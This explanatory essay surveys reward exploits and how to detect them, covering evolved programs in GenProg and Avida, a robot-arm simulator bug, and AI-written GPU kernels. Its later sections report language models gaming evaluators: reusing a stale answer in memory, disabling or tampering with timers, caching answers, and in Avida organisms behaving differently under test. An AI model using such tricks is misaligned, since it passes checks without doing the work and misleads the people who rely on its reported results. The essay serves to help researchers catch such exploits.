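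The two versions may also imply different faults in the test. If the test treated a missing file as empty, only programs that output nothing would match it. For every program to pass, the test must have ignored their output. This can happen with diff, a standard Unix tool that lists the differences between two files. If one file is missing, diff lists no differences and sends an error message through a separate channel. A test that checked only the list would then award full marks. Neither account gives the code, so this is only one possible explanation.

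### How fast a good program spreads

When only one test checks for the bug, even a genuine repair makes the best score jump, because a program either passes that test or fails it. Schulte and colleagues found that most of their repairs needed only a few edits, and some needed only a single swap of two instructions. The number of programs with perfect scores is more informative than the best score, because a genuine repair normally starts in one program and has to spread.

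Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, estimate how long this takes. They define the takeover time as the number of generations before one best individual has become all but one of the population. Suppose that the computer chooses each parent as in Feldt's experiment, but from two random programs instead of five, which is called a tournament of two. Let Q be the share of programs without the repair. The tournament selects one of these only if both draws are unrepaired, which has a probability of Q². The share is therefore squared in every generation, and after t generations it is

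Qₜ = Q₀^(2ᵗ).

In a population of n programs, Q starts at 1 − 1/n, and takeover is complete when it reaches 1/n. Solving for t gives approximately

t = log₂ n + log₂(ln n).

For 40 programs this is 5.3 + 1.9, or about seven generations.

Schulte and colleagues used 40 programs with tournaments of three. Each generation therefore cubes the share of unrepaired programs, and the same reasoning gives a takeover time of about 4.5 generations. The table lists the expected number of repaired programs if only selection affects it.

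| Generation | Tournaments of two | Tournaments of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 19.8 |
| 4 | 13.3 | 34.9 |
| 5 | 22.2 | 39.9 |
| 6 | 32.1 | 40.0 |
| 7 | 38.4 | 40.0 |

As in Feldt's runs, random changes would slow the spread. In the 2010 experiments, mutation produced 90 per cent of the new variants, and Le Goues and colleagues estimate that only about 30 per cent of mutations to source code are harmless. Schulte and colleagues also stopped each search at the first success, so a genuine repair would have had no time to spread. If the run with the deleted files followed the same rule, copying could not explain why so many programs had perfect scores.

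Several programs might still have found a repair independently. One of the test programs, a dictionary tool called look, had a bug so easy that GenProg needed an average of only 8.5 test runs to repair its C code. At that rate, about five of 40 variants would succeed, but a bug this easy should be repaired in the first generation. Five generations of 40 programs without a success would suggest a harder bug. If each program had more than a 1.5 per cent chance of success, 200 failures in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. With a chance no higher than that, the next generation should contain fewer than one perfect program on average, so 20 or 30 would be extraordinary.

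This argument assumes that the chance of success stays about the same. But a useful partial change might spread through the population first, leaving many programs one edit away from a repair. The average score would then probably rise before the perfect programs appeared, and those programs would share the earlier change.

### A change in the evaluator

If the evaluator changes, every program's score can change at once. Goldberg and Deb assume that an individual's score stays fixed, and Schulte and colleagues describe each variant's test as independent of the others. Deleting the target files broke both assumptions, because one program's run changed the scores of programs tested later.

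A program's score would then depend more on when it was tested than on its ancestry. If the fifteenth of 40 programs deleted the files, the first 14 would keep their low scores, the other 26 would receive full marks, and so would all 40 in the next generation. Listing the scores in the order of testing would show exactly where they changed, but sorting them from best to worst would hide this.

An even simpler check is to score the original faulty program again. It should still fail the test that exposes the bug, so if it passes, the evaluator has changed. GenProg already had a similar "sanity check", which Weimer describes as checking that the original program compiles, passes all the ordinary tests and fails all the bug tests. It caught a large fraction of the team's early difficulties in reproducing bugs. Repeating it after every generation would have revealed the missing files without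 anyone reading a program, though someone would still have had to find which program deleted them.

A simultaneous jump in scores can have causes other than a program tampering with the evaluator. Weimer found that large open-source projects contain some badly designed tests, including one that passes only if the date is before 31 December 2012. Every program would start to fail that test on that day. A researcher who corrects a faulty test mid-run can also shift all the scores together.

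Many exploits don't raise scores across the whole population at once. H59 raised only its own Worth. Feldt's brake simulator had its fault from the start, so programs that exploited it had to spread by copying. A language model that rewrites the code that times its program may change only one result. So a population-wide jump is useful evidence only when the programs share whatever has changed.

### Empty lists, crashes and sleeping programs

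GenProg also earned full marks without altering any files. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only that the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. The tests presumably checked for a number larger than the one after it, and an empty list contains no such pair. Checking that the output had the same length as the input would have exposed this, and checking that it contained the same numbers would have been safer still.

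In another case, a program passed PHP's tests by crashing. Weimer says this happened because PHP's test software and GenProg's interpreted a status number from the operating system differently. He does not give the details, but Unix calculates this number by multiplying the program's exit code, which is zero for success, by 256 and adding the number of any signal that killed the program. An ordinary failure with exit code 1 gives 256, while a crash from an illegal memory access typically gives 11 or 139. Software that divides by 256 and ignores the remainder gets 1 for the ordinary failure but 0 for the crash, so it records the crash as a success.

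Other programs slept forever. The researchers had limited the processor time a program could use, to stop endless loops, but a sleeping program uses almost none. Neither Weimer nor Lehman and colleagues say that these programs passed any tests, so the programs may have evaded the limit without earning a high score. Measuring elapsed time would have revealed the problem, as with the paused Tetris game. Schulte and colleagues used a timeout of eight seconds for each test.

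Neither account explains how the researchers noticed the empty lists or the sleeping programs, and Weimer does not explain how they noticed the crashes. GenProg is supposed to produce perfect scores, so we can't assume that a perfect score led them to the empty lists. Reading the proposed repair before using it would also have revealed the problem. The sleeping programs could have attracted attention by holding up the experiment.

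Weimer mentions an outside warning in one case, when some variants sent so many emails to developers that Amazon, whose computers the team was renting, told the team it suspected spam. Other variants shut down the command shell that had started them, or used so much memory that the operating system sometimes killed GenProg itself. Weimer does not suggest that these harmful side effects raised any variant's score.

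Isolating the programs can prevent some of this damage. Schulte and colleagues ran their variants in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that protects the real one, but still left out two programs because their test set-up could not contain the badly behaved variants. Schulte, DiLorenzo and colleagues, who later repaired programs on Nokia smartphones, concluded that "Sandboxing is crucial". However, a virtual machine does not protect target files stored inside it. Keeping the files and the comparison outside, where a variant cannot change them, would work much like Lenat's protected meta-level.

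Weimer also recommends running the tests on programs that should fail, such as an empty program, one that loops forever and one that always crashes. The empty program would have passed the sorting test and the crashing program would have passed PHP's tests, which would have revealed both faults before evolution began. The endless loop would not have revealed the problem with sleeping programs, because it uses processor time and the limit would have stopped it. None of the three would have deleted the target files, so the researchers would still have needed to repeat the sanity check during the run.

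## Avida and OSCAR-6: progress curves with the wrong shape

When one of GenProg's programs deleted the target files, scores jumped across the whole population. A curve can also look wrong without a jump. In Avida, a system of self-copying programs, replication rates rose after an experimenter tried to keep them flat, which led to the discovery of an exploit. In experiments with OSCAR-6, a simulated robot arm, evolution took five times as long as before, and this led to the discovery of a fault in the simulator.

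### Programs that copy themselves

An Avida organism is a short program that copies its own instructions, one at a time, into a new organism. Experiments typically start from a hand-written, 50-instruction ancestor that can only replicate. Copying errors introduce mutations, and the replication rate is the score.

Avida rewards organisms with faster reproduction for performing tasks, which are small calculations on numbers it supplies. For example, a mutation might let an organism read a number and output it again, or add two numbers together (Discover, 2005). The organisms have no bodies, so researchers can't film their behaviour and instead follow a run through columns of numbers that scroll down a screen.

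### A line that should have stayed flat

Charles Ofria, who directed the Digital Evolution Laboratory at Michigan State University, was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. An organism could do better by performing tasks, which made it faster, or by becoming robust, so that mutations harmed it less. He wanted to study robustness alone, so he tried to stop the organisms from getting faster.

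Lehman and colleagues, who include Ofria, report that Ofria set the system to pause at every mutation and measure how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. This should have stopped replication rates from improving. They stayed constant at first, but later began to rise.

Ofria was confused at first, then realised he had been using the same input numbers in every test. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. They appeared unable to copy themselves, so the system let them stay in the population, where they replicated faster than their parents.

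The rising curve must have come from the main population, since a plot of the test results would have shown no improvement. An organism that really cannot replicate leaves no descendants, so a log that listed test results beside family trees would have shown organisms that appeared unable to replicate in the test but had many descendants.

In his earlier account in Discover, Ofria wrote that the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test, but he did not mention that they stopped replicating. The system deleted only mutants that scored higher than their parents, so either response would have protected a mutant. Suppose an ordinary organism has a replication rate of 1 and a task doubles it. A mutant that skips the task during the test scores 1, the same as its parent, and a mutant that stops copying scores 0.

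### How the response could evolve

The organisms did not need to know anything about the test, although Ofria jokes in the article that they told themselves "Let's play dead". Two ordinary mutations could have been enough. Suppose the test always supplies the number 12. The first mutation makes a program skip part of its code when it receives 12. This does not make the program faster, so it passes the test. In one of its descendants, a second mutation adds a task to the skipped part. The descendant performs the task on every number except 12, so it also passes the test but replicates faster in the main population.

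Ofria's filter deleted every improvement that the test detected, so only improvements the test missed could spread. Because the test determined which mutants survived, selection now acted on the test result as well as the replication rate.

The trick may also have appeared well before the curve visibly rose. Suppose that one mutant in a population of 1,000 replicates 10 per cent faster than the rest. After 48 generations, its descendants make up about 9 per cent of the population, and the average replication rate has risen by less than 1 per cent. About 25 generations later, they make up half the population.

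### Why random inputs were not enough

As a first fix, Ofria drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the main environment's inputs, so that no particular number identified a test.

Randomisation fully solved a similar problem in a later experiment by Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, which Lehman and colleagues also describe. Simulated agents had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Some networks did well with almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by eating every second object. Once the researchers randomised the order, this strategy was right only half the time.

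In Avida, randomisation slowed the improvement but did not stop it, because an organism could still profit from performing a task only some of the time. It could have used the random inputs to decide when, for example by performing the task only when the first number was even. An organism that performs a task half the time has a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and the survivors then replicate faster.

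Mutants that perform the task half the time can spread because the survivors' faster replication soon makes up for the losses in the test. Suppose again that the task doubles the replication rate, so these mutants average 1.5 times the ordinary rate. Of 100 such mutants, about 50 survive the test. The system tests only new mutants, so exact copies of the survivors are not tested. Relative to ordinary organisms, the 50 survivors grow to 75 after one generation and about 113 after two, which is already more than the original 100. After ten generations there are nearly 2,900.

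Offspring with a new mutation do have to take the test again. If the system compares them with the low rate that their parent showed in its own test, half of them fail. When a fraction u of all offspring carry a new mutation, the family grows each generation by a factor of

1.5 × (1 − u/2).

| Offspring with a new mutation | Growth per generation |
|---|---|
| None | 1.50 |
| 20 per cent | 1.35 |
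| 50 per cent | 1.13 |
| Two-thirds | 1.00 |
| All | 0.75 |

On these assumptions, performing the task half the time is worthwhile as long as fewer than two-thirds of offspring carry a new mutation. If all of them do, the task has to more than triple the replication rate to be worthwhile.

Repeating the test would have caught most organisms that perform the task often, but missed many that perform it rarely. An organism that performs it half the time has about a 0.1 per cent chance of passing ten tests with fresh inputs. One that performs it a tenth of the time has a 35 per cent chance, and still replicates 10 per cent faster on average.

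### Tracking each lineage

Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. An organism could no longer behave differently in the test than outside it, because the system now measured the replication that actually produced its offspring.

Comparing an organism with its whole lineage is also safer than comparing it only with its parent. If the rule used only the parent and allowed a 1 per cent increase for chance variation, a lineage could become 2.7 times as fast in 100 generations without breaking the rule.

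The organisms' high replication rates were real, unlike the scores of GenProg's broken programs, but the low rates measured in the test were false. The case still fits the definition of a reward exploit, because the organisms gained their advantage through a flaw in the procedure meant to hold them back.

### What Ofria's team published in 2001

Lehman and colleagues connect this case with *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (Wilke, Wang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2001), which Ofria co-wrote. The team evolved 40 pairs of populations. Both populations in a pair had the same ancestor and environment, but one had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the most common type of organism in the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as the most common type in the other. When the team made these two types compete at a range of mutation rates,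 the slower one won in all 12 cases once the mutation rate was high enough.

The slower organisms won because mutations did less damage to their offspring. Suppose a fast organism makes 1.5 copies for every copy a slow one makes, but only half of its offspring work, compared with 90 per cent of the slow one's. The fast organism then produces 0.75 working offspring for every 0.9 the slow one produces. According to Caltech's summary of the study, selection at high mutation rates acts on a group of related mutants rather than on an individual. The researchers called this "survival of the flattest" because robust organisms sit on flatter parts of the fitness surface, where a small genetic change has little effect on fitness.

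The paper's abstract does not mention the filter or organisms that play dead. The experiment it describes let replication rates change and used competitions to weigh speed against robustness, so the filter was unnecessary. The paper confirms that Ofria was working on this question, but the evidence for the exploit comes from his recollections.

The date is also uncertain. *Nature* received the paper in December 2000, which suggests an early date if the filter belonged to the same project. But in May 2005 *Discover* said the episode had happened "not long ago". Ofria told the magazine that he could not get the organisms to stop adapting, so he may not yet have found the final repair, or the article may have left it out.

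### The arm that learned too slowly

In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to control OSCAR-6, a robot arm that had to reach a target point in mid-air. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long as before.

When they watched the arm, they found that its main motor did not work. Lehman and colleagues, who include both researchers, trace this to a bug that arose when they changed the simulator. The arm could not turn directly towards targets far from its starting position. Instead, it slowly turned its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot towards the target. It repeated this until it reached the target.

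The difference in speed between the two movements may have been essential. Suppose friction holds the base in place against turning forces of up to 10 newton metres, and the forearm has a moment of inertia of 0.5 kilogram metres squared. Speeding the forearm up to 5 radians per second over half a second takes 5 newton metres, so the base stays still. Stopping it within 0.05 seconds takes 50 newton metres, which is enough to turn the base. A gentle swing in the other direction then returns the elbow to its starting position without undoing the turn. The simulator may have treated friction differently, but a similar asymmetry would explain why the arm moved slowly one way and fast the other.

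The slow progress revealed a broken motor, not a reward exploit. The arm reached its targets, and the fault made them harder to reach without adding unearned points to its score. The networks eventually learned the task, so the final scores could have looked normal.

In another experiment in the collection, a team deliberately locked a robot's gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to do little more than push a small box around a table. Evolution produced a similar workaround, in which the arm struck the box in ways that forced the fingers open and wedged it between them. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of positions. A count of those positions would have been higher than expected, although Lehman and colleagues do not say what the team noticed first.

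### Expected curves and the need for a picture

Ofria could predict a flat line because his system was supposed to delete every faster mutant, so a sustained rise meant that the filter was failing. Moriarty and Miikkulainen had only earlier runs to compare with. A slow run may just be unlucky, because evolution depends on chance. If they measured the time in hours instead of generations, a slower computer or simulator could also have caused the delay.

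An unexpected change in speed can also be genuine. In one Avida experiment, organisms evolved the ability to check whether two numbers are equal, a difficult task, in 23 of 50 runs. When Ofria limited the supply of numbers, they evolved it in all 50, in a fifth of the time. He told Discover that the result "just floored" him and that he checked it in many ways. At the original success rate, the chance of 50 successes in 50 runs is about one in 70 million billion, so luck could not explain the result. He suspected that the shortage had let several species coexist, which gave the ability more chances to evolve.

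The experimenters noticed the anomaly themselves in both the Avida filter case and the OSCAR-6 case, but outsiders can also spot one. Reviewers of another Avida paper pointed out that its data fell into two groups, and the researchers found that one group of organisms had genomes about twice as long as the other. A mutation had added a second copy instruction to the loop that copies the genome, so the program copied two instructions between checks for whether it had finished. With a genome of 51 instructions, it would check after 50 and 52, miss the end, and copy the whole genome again before stopping at 102.

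Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look at their simulated solutions regularly. This worked for OSCAR-6, where the strange elbow movement showed at once that the arm could not turn normally. It would not have helped Ofria, because his organisms gave no comparable visible sign. He had to notice how his test differed from the main environment to find the cause.

Even for the arm, a picture was convenient but not necessary. Moriarty and Miikkulainen could have sent a command to each motor in turn and checked whether its joint angle changed. They could also have run an old, successful network in the modified simulator. If it failed to reach distant targets, they would have known before starting evolution that the simulator had changed.

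## GPU code reported as faster than the hardware allows

Researchers now use language models to make other programs run faster, scoring the results by running time. Much of this work concerns graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. A kernel is a small program that a GPU runs in thousands of parallel threads, for instance to multiply two matrices, and CUDA is NVIDIA's system for writing kernels. Like an Avida organism, a kernel has no visible behavior to film. But a chip can move only so many bytes and do only so many calculations per second, which limits the speed of a kernel that does the required computation, just as conservation of energy limits the speed of a simulated creature.

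### How researchers measure a speed-up

The usual score is a ratio:

speed-up = baseline's running time / new kernel's running time.

The baseline is normally the same calculation written in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, contains 250 such calculations. The evaluator runs both versions on the same random inputs, checks that the outputs match within a small tolerance, and times them.

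The main processor starts a kernel on the GPU and continues without waiting for it to finish. The evaluator therefore has to wait for the GPU before reading the clock. If it doesn't, or if the kernel runs work in a queue that the timer doesn't track, the recorded time is too short.

Ordinary gains are modest. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) that OpenAI's o3-mini-high sped up GPU code by a factor of 1.81. Taking the best result from several models on each problem raised this to 2.01. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, later ran a group of agents on 235 problems for three weeks and achieved an average speed-up of 38 per cent.

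A much larger speedup may only mean that the baseline was slow. In July 2026, *Auto-research with codex*, by sankalp, reported a kernel 232 times as fast as the baseline in a contest run by the programming community GPU MODE. The next person up the leaderboard was a principal engineer at NVIDIA, so the result was not extraordinary compared with the other entries.

### The least time a kernel needs

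A GPU can calculate and move data at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the limit:

minimum time = max(operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes / memory bandwidth).

Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* works through an example on NVIDIA's H100 chip. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion. At the chip's peak of 990 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, this takes about 0.14 milliseconds. The kernel also has to read two matrices and write one, about 100 million bytes, which takes 0.03 milliseconds at 3.35 trillion bytes per second. A logged time of 0.05 milliseconds must therefore be wrong, even though it would be long enough to move the data.

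The lab calls this estimate very conservative, because it assumes that the kernel uses the chip perfectly and starts instantly. Real kernels take longer, so the lab advises a closer look even at a kernel that only matches the limit.

Other calculations are limited by how fast the GPU can read and write memory. Multiplying a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, only scales each row by one number. If the matrix has 4,096 rows and columns of 32-bit numbers, a kernel has to read 67 million bytes and write another 67 million, which takes at least 0.04 milliseconds, and the 17 million multiplications add almost no time to that.

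KernelBench's PyTorch baseline for this task does not use the shortcut. If it performs the full multiplication, including the zeros, it needs 137 billion operations, which would take about 2 milliseconds at the H100's ordinary 32-bit rate of roughly 67 trillion operations per second. A legitimate kernel could therefore be about 50 times as fast as the baseline without exceeding any hardware limit.

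### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented a system that evolved GPU kernels automatically. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how several language models together proposed four kernels per round for ten rounds, or 40 per task. The evaluator tested them, and the next prompt included up to five correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest. The team reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch for 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 on those tasks.

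That median was in line with what METR had found six days earlier, but the largest speed-ups were not. The table lists the four largest from the team's highlight tables, with the faults that Sakana's researchers later identified in the tasks.

| Task | Speed-up | Fault in the task |
|---|---|---|
| 3D convolution, normalisation, mean | 84.67 | Output hardly depends on the input |
| Transposed 3D convolution, mean, softmax | 84.01 | Output hardly depends on the input; wasteful baseline |
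| Multiplication by a diagonal matrix | 56.76 | Wasteful baseline |
| Matrix multiplication, then sum, maximum and other steps | 21.08 | Wasteful baseline |

A more serious problem soon emerged when third parties tried and failed to verify the speed-ups, according to the news report *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, credits a Twitter user who had examined some of the kernels, but the sentence Clark attributes to that user is one the news report quotes from Sakana's own statement. Neither account explains what first aroused suspicion. The size of the claims is the obvious explanation, but someone may have tried to use a kernel and found it slow.

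The essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes the flaw, which Sakana had not detected before the release. It worked like this:

1. The evaluator ran the PyTorch version, which left the correct answer in a block of GPU memory.
2. The new kernel reused the same block for its own output.
3. The kernel did nothing, so the old answer stayed in place.
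4. The evaluator read the block, found the correct answer and accepted the kernel.

As with GenProg's text files, the evaluator had left the answer where a candidate could access it. Overwriting the block with random numbers before running the new kernel would have exposed the trick.

By 24 February Sakana had acknowledged in a statement that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluator, which sometimes let kernels bypass the correctness check. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, a summary of a Nikkei Asia report, quotes Ha's preliminary estimate that the real gains would be closer to 10 to 100 per cent, or speed-ups of 1.1 to 2 times.

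In September, the company's researchers published fuller measurements in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A revised system averaged a speed-up of 3.13 on 200 KernelBench tasks. When the researchers excluded nearly 90 tasks with faults like those in the table, the average fell to 1.49, within Ha's range. The paper includes the code of two "cheating" kernels, with speed-ups of 51 and 124. If 3.13 is an ordinary mean over all 200 tasks, these two kernels alone contribute almost 0.9 to it.

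It is debatable whether either kernel cheats. The first multiplies by a diagonal matrix by scaling each row, and its 51-fold speed-up is about what the hardware estimate allows. The second is meant to apply softmax to a list with only one entry. Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, so the result here is always 1, and the kernel writes that constant and ignores the input. Its answer is correct, but the task is useless as a test of speed. Both differ from the kernel that did nothing and was credited with PyTorch's answer.

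Before Sakana's launch, METR had already reported removing 43 faulty KernelBench tasks from its own study. The September paper introduced a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which varies the inputs and starting values. In these tests, some kernels that were fast on the input size used in development lost their advantage on other sizes.

### METR's search for anomalous scores

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) covers several models but concentrates on OpenAI's o3. METR's staff looked for runs with unusually high scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and inspected them by hand. In one task, the model had to write a fast kernel for computing running totals and could read the code that scored the kernel.

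One of o3's solutions found and returned the answer that the evaluator had already calculated. It also stopped the timer from waiting for the GPU, so the solution appeared to finish almost instantly. Another returned an object that the evaluator would judge equal to anything. In a further attempt, o3 tampered with the time measurement so that it could record any time.

METR deliberately looked for these exploits by starting from high scores, but this revealed only some of the attempts. When it then read every o3 run in the three groups of tasks where it had found exploits this way, it found far more attempts, many of which had failed and so had not earned high scores.

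The method did not work on HCAST, another set of tasks, because scores there cannot exceed 1 and many are pass or fail, so an honest success looks the same as a fake one. METR instead had a second AI model read the runs and flag suspicious ones for people to check. This review found exploits in 0.7 per cent of o3's HCAST runs. Exploits were more than 43 times as common in o3's RE-Bench runs, which implies a rate of about 30 per cent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually used an exploit in every run.

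METR compared the two methods on runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Both methods found two exploits, only the AI reader found another two, and only checking for high scores found a fifth. Checking scores therefore found three of the five known exploits. Both methods produced many false alarms, so METR used them only to choose runs for manual review.

Exploits were often easy to confirm because o3 described its plan openly, in one case calling it a "cheating route" in a code comment. Without such a comment, a reviewer may need to know the task well and read the code closely to tell a clever optimization from an exploit.

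### Benchmarks that calculate a limit

By 2026, benchmark designers were building the hardware limit into the score. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, describe NVIDIA's set of 235 problems for its B200 chip. For each problem, software estimates the minimum time T_min from the number of operations and bytes. With a baseline time T_b and a measured time T, the score is

S = 1 / (1 + (T − T_min) / (T_b − T_min)).

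If T_min is 50 microseconds and T_b is 100, a kernel that takes 100 microseconds scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that takes 50 scores 1. A reported time of 40 would give 1.25, which is above the maximum.

Lin and colleagues treat a result faster than the hardware limit as an "audit signal" rather than rejecting it automatically. They check both the kernel and the limit, since either may be wrong. Their software calculates the limit from the sizes of the inputs and ignores their values, so a kernel can legitimately beat it when the data contain repetition or the answer simplifies. The softmax task is an extreme example. The limit also assumes that the data start in main memory. A small input already in the chip's faster cache could make a legitimate kernel look impossibly fast, so the benchmark clears the cache before each timed run.

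A kernel's speed-up over PyTorch is a poor substitute for this comparison. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between speed-up and distance from the hardware limit. A kernel can be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum time the hardware allows.

The benchmark rejected 589 (14.5 per cent) of the submissions that AI agents made while producing its baselines. It caught them with other checks, including tests run during kernel execution and a language model that read the code. Lin and colleagues do not report how many of the 589 beat the hardware limit. The table lists the most common types, with an estimate of whether each could have stayed within that limit.

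| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all | Could it stay within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers | 259 | 6.4% | Yes, when memory sets the limit |
| Altering the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | Yes, by reporting a plausible time |
| Hiding work from the timer | 100 | 2.5% | Yes, by hiding only part of it |
| Reusing a stored answer | 67 | 1.6% | Yes, if copying the answer takes long enough |

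*CANN Bench* (2026) likewise compares kernels with hardware and algorithmic limits, but on NPUs, a different kind of AI chip. It also requires evidence that the submitted kernel ran on the chip during the measurement. That check would catch a kernel that calls an existing library instead of doing the work itself, even if its running time is plausible.

### Exploits that stay within the limit

A model can pass a speed check without writing faster code. *Kevin* (2025), a model trained by reinforcement learning to write kernels, sometimes copied the PyTorch code. The copy counted as a correct answer with a speed-up of 1.0 and earned a reward. In other cases it wrote a faulty kernel and added an instruction to fall back on PyTorch if the kernel failed. Its developers found both tricks in the generated code and gave zero reward to programs that contained the telltale commands.

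Most legitimate kernels run well below the hardware limit, so an exploit can inflate a kernel's measured speed without passing that limit. If a kernel takes three times the minimum possible time, up to two-thirds of its running time can go unmeasured before the result becomes impossible. Returning a stored answer may not produce an impossible time at all. In the diagonal-matrix example, copying a finished result reads 67 million bytes and writes 67 million, exactly as much as doing the calculation.

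Comparing a kernel's time with the hardware limit can also miss exploits on very small tasks. A kernel that reads a million bytes and writes a million bytes needs at least 0.6 microseconds on an H100, but starting any kernel typically takes a few microseconds, so even an empty kernel would not appear impossibly fast. The Scaling Intelligence Lab has since enlarged many KernelBench tasks so that the starting time no longer dominates the measurement. One of them now takes 6.97 milliseconds instead of 0.013, which should also make a kernel that does nothing much easier to detect.

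*The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* describes a July 2026 leaderboard entry whose time looked implausible only in comparison with its rivals' times. Twinkle, the AI agent that wrote the entry, also wrote this account. Entries in the contest, also run by GPU MODE, had to compute eigendecompositions, which break a matrix into characteristic directions and scaling factors. Twinkle's entry averaged 1.203 milliseconds over thirteen workloads, compared with 7.100 for second place. The agent's owner saw the ranking and asked how this was possible.

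The evaluator ran the program once on each matrix to check its answers, then timed it on the same matrices. The program stored each answer during the check. During timing, it identified each matrix from 256 sampled numbers and returned the stored result. The answers were correct, so every check passed.

A speed limit based on memory bandwidth would have missed the lookup. The largest workloads contained 640 matrices of size 512 × 512, so a program that processed them all had to read and write 1.34 billion bytes. On a B200, which moves 8 trillion bytes per second, that takes at least 0.17 milliseconds. The lookup probably took several times longer than that, because it had to sample the numbers and copy them to the CPU. A limit based on arithmetic is hard to set for this problem, since different methods need very different numbers of operations.

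The owner discovered the exploit by first noticing the reported speed, although the agent had deliberately written the cache and put the word "reuse" in the file name. The entry no longer appears in the ranking. The agent's best legitimate program averaged 29.9 milliseconds.

*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports the same kind of exploit, in which agents achieved implausibly large speed-ups by returning stored outputs after the first run. The humans did not review the kernel code, so they depended heavily on the measurements. They responded by adding rules against such exploits to every agent's initial prompt. METR's results give some reason to doubt this remedy. When METR told o3 not to cheat on one optimization task, the model still planned an exploit in most of its 20 attempts, though newer models may follow such instructions more reliably.

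Changing the test is safer than relying on hardware limits alone. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes a study that evaluates agents' code on tasks the agents cannot see, to separate real improvement from a higher score on the visible test. For the eigendecomposition contest, Twinkle proposes using a new matrix for every timed run, so that programs cannot reuse stored answers. An organiser could also compare a program's first run with its later ones. A program that takes about 30 milliseconds for a new matrix and 1.2 milliseconds for a repeated one is looking up its answers, even though neither time breaks a hardware limit.

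## Automatic detectors that read only numbers

In the eigendecomposition contest, a person had to notice the suspicious time. Software can also detect suspicious runs, by calculating a warning number from a run's scores, actions or outputs. Most of these detectors need something beyond an ordinary training curve, such as a trusted agent for comparison or a second measure of success.

### Comparing an agent with a trusted one

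Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built an early benchmark for such detectors. They first studied when exploits appear, using four simulated settings: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained agents on them, and scored the agents by the true reward, which the agents had never received. For five of the nine, more capable agents earned less true reward, and in four of those five the drop was abrupt.

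In one traffic task, the true reward favoured short journeys, but the agent was trained on average speed. Small neural networks merged their car onto the highway, which slowed the other drivers slightly, while larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose that 20 cars drive at 20 metres per second, but that all 21 drive at 18 if another car merges. If that car stops on the ramp instead, the average is 20 × 20 / 21 ≈ 19, so the score is higher even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

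Pan and colleagues saw the jump when they plotted reward against network size rather than training time. Someone who trained only the large network might have seen just a rising curve, and results from smaller networks would not have predicted the change.

For the detection task, they supplied a trusted agent for each problem, usually a small network with acceptable but not outstanding results. Their baseline detectors work like this:

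1. Run the unknown agent in the simulator.
2. At regular intervals, record how likely it is to choose each action.
3. Calculate how likely the trusted agent would be to choose each action in the same situation.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
5. Combine the distances from the whole run, by taking either their mean or their range.

One of the distances is the Hellinger distance, which Pan and colleagues define as

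½ × Σ(√p − √q)²,

where p and q are the two agents' probabilities for an action. In the COVID-19 simulation, an agent can tighten restrictions, loosen them or leave them alone. If the unknown agent's probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the trusted agent's are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the distance is about 0.33. Identical agents have a distance of 0, and agents that never choose the same action have a distance of 1. The other measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, serves the same purpose.

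The table lists the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic agent a higher warning number than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Task | Problematic agents | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, goals wrongly weighted | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the ramp | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
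| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, goals wrongly weighted | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

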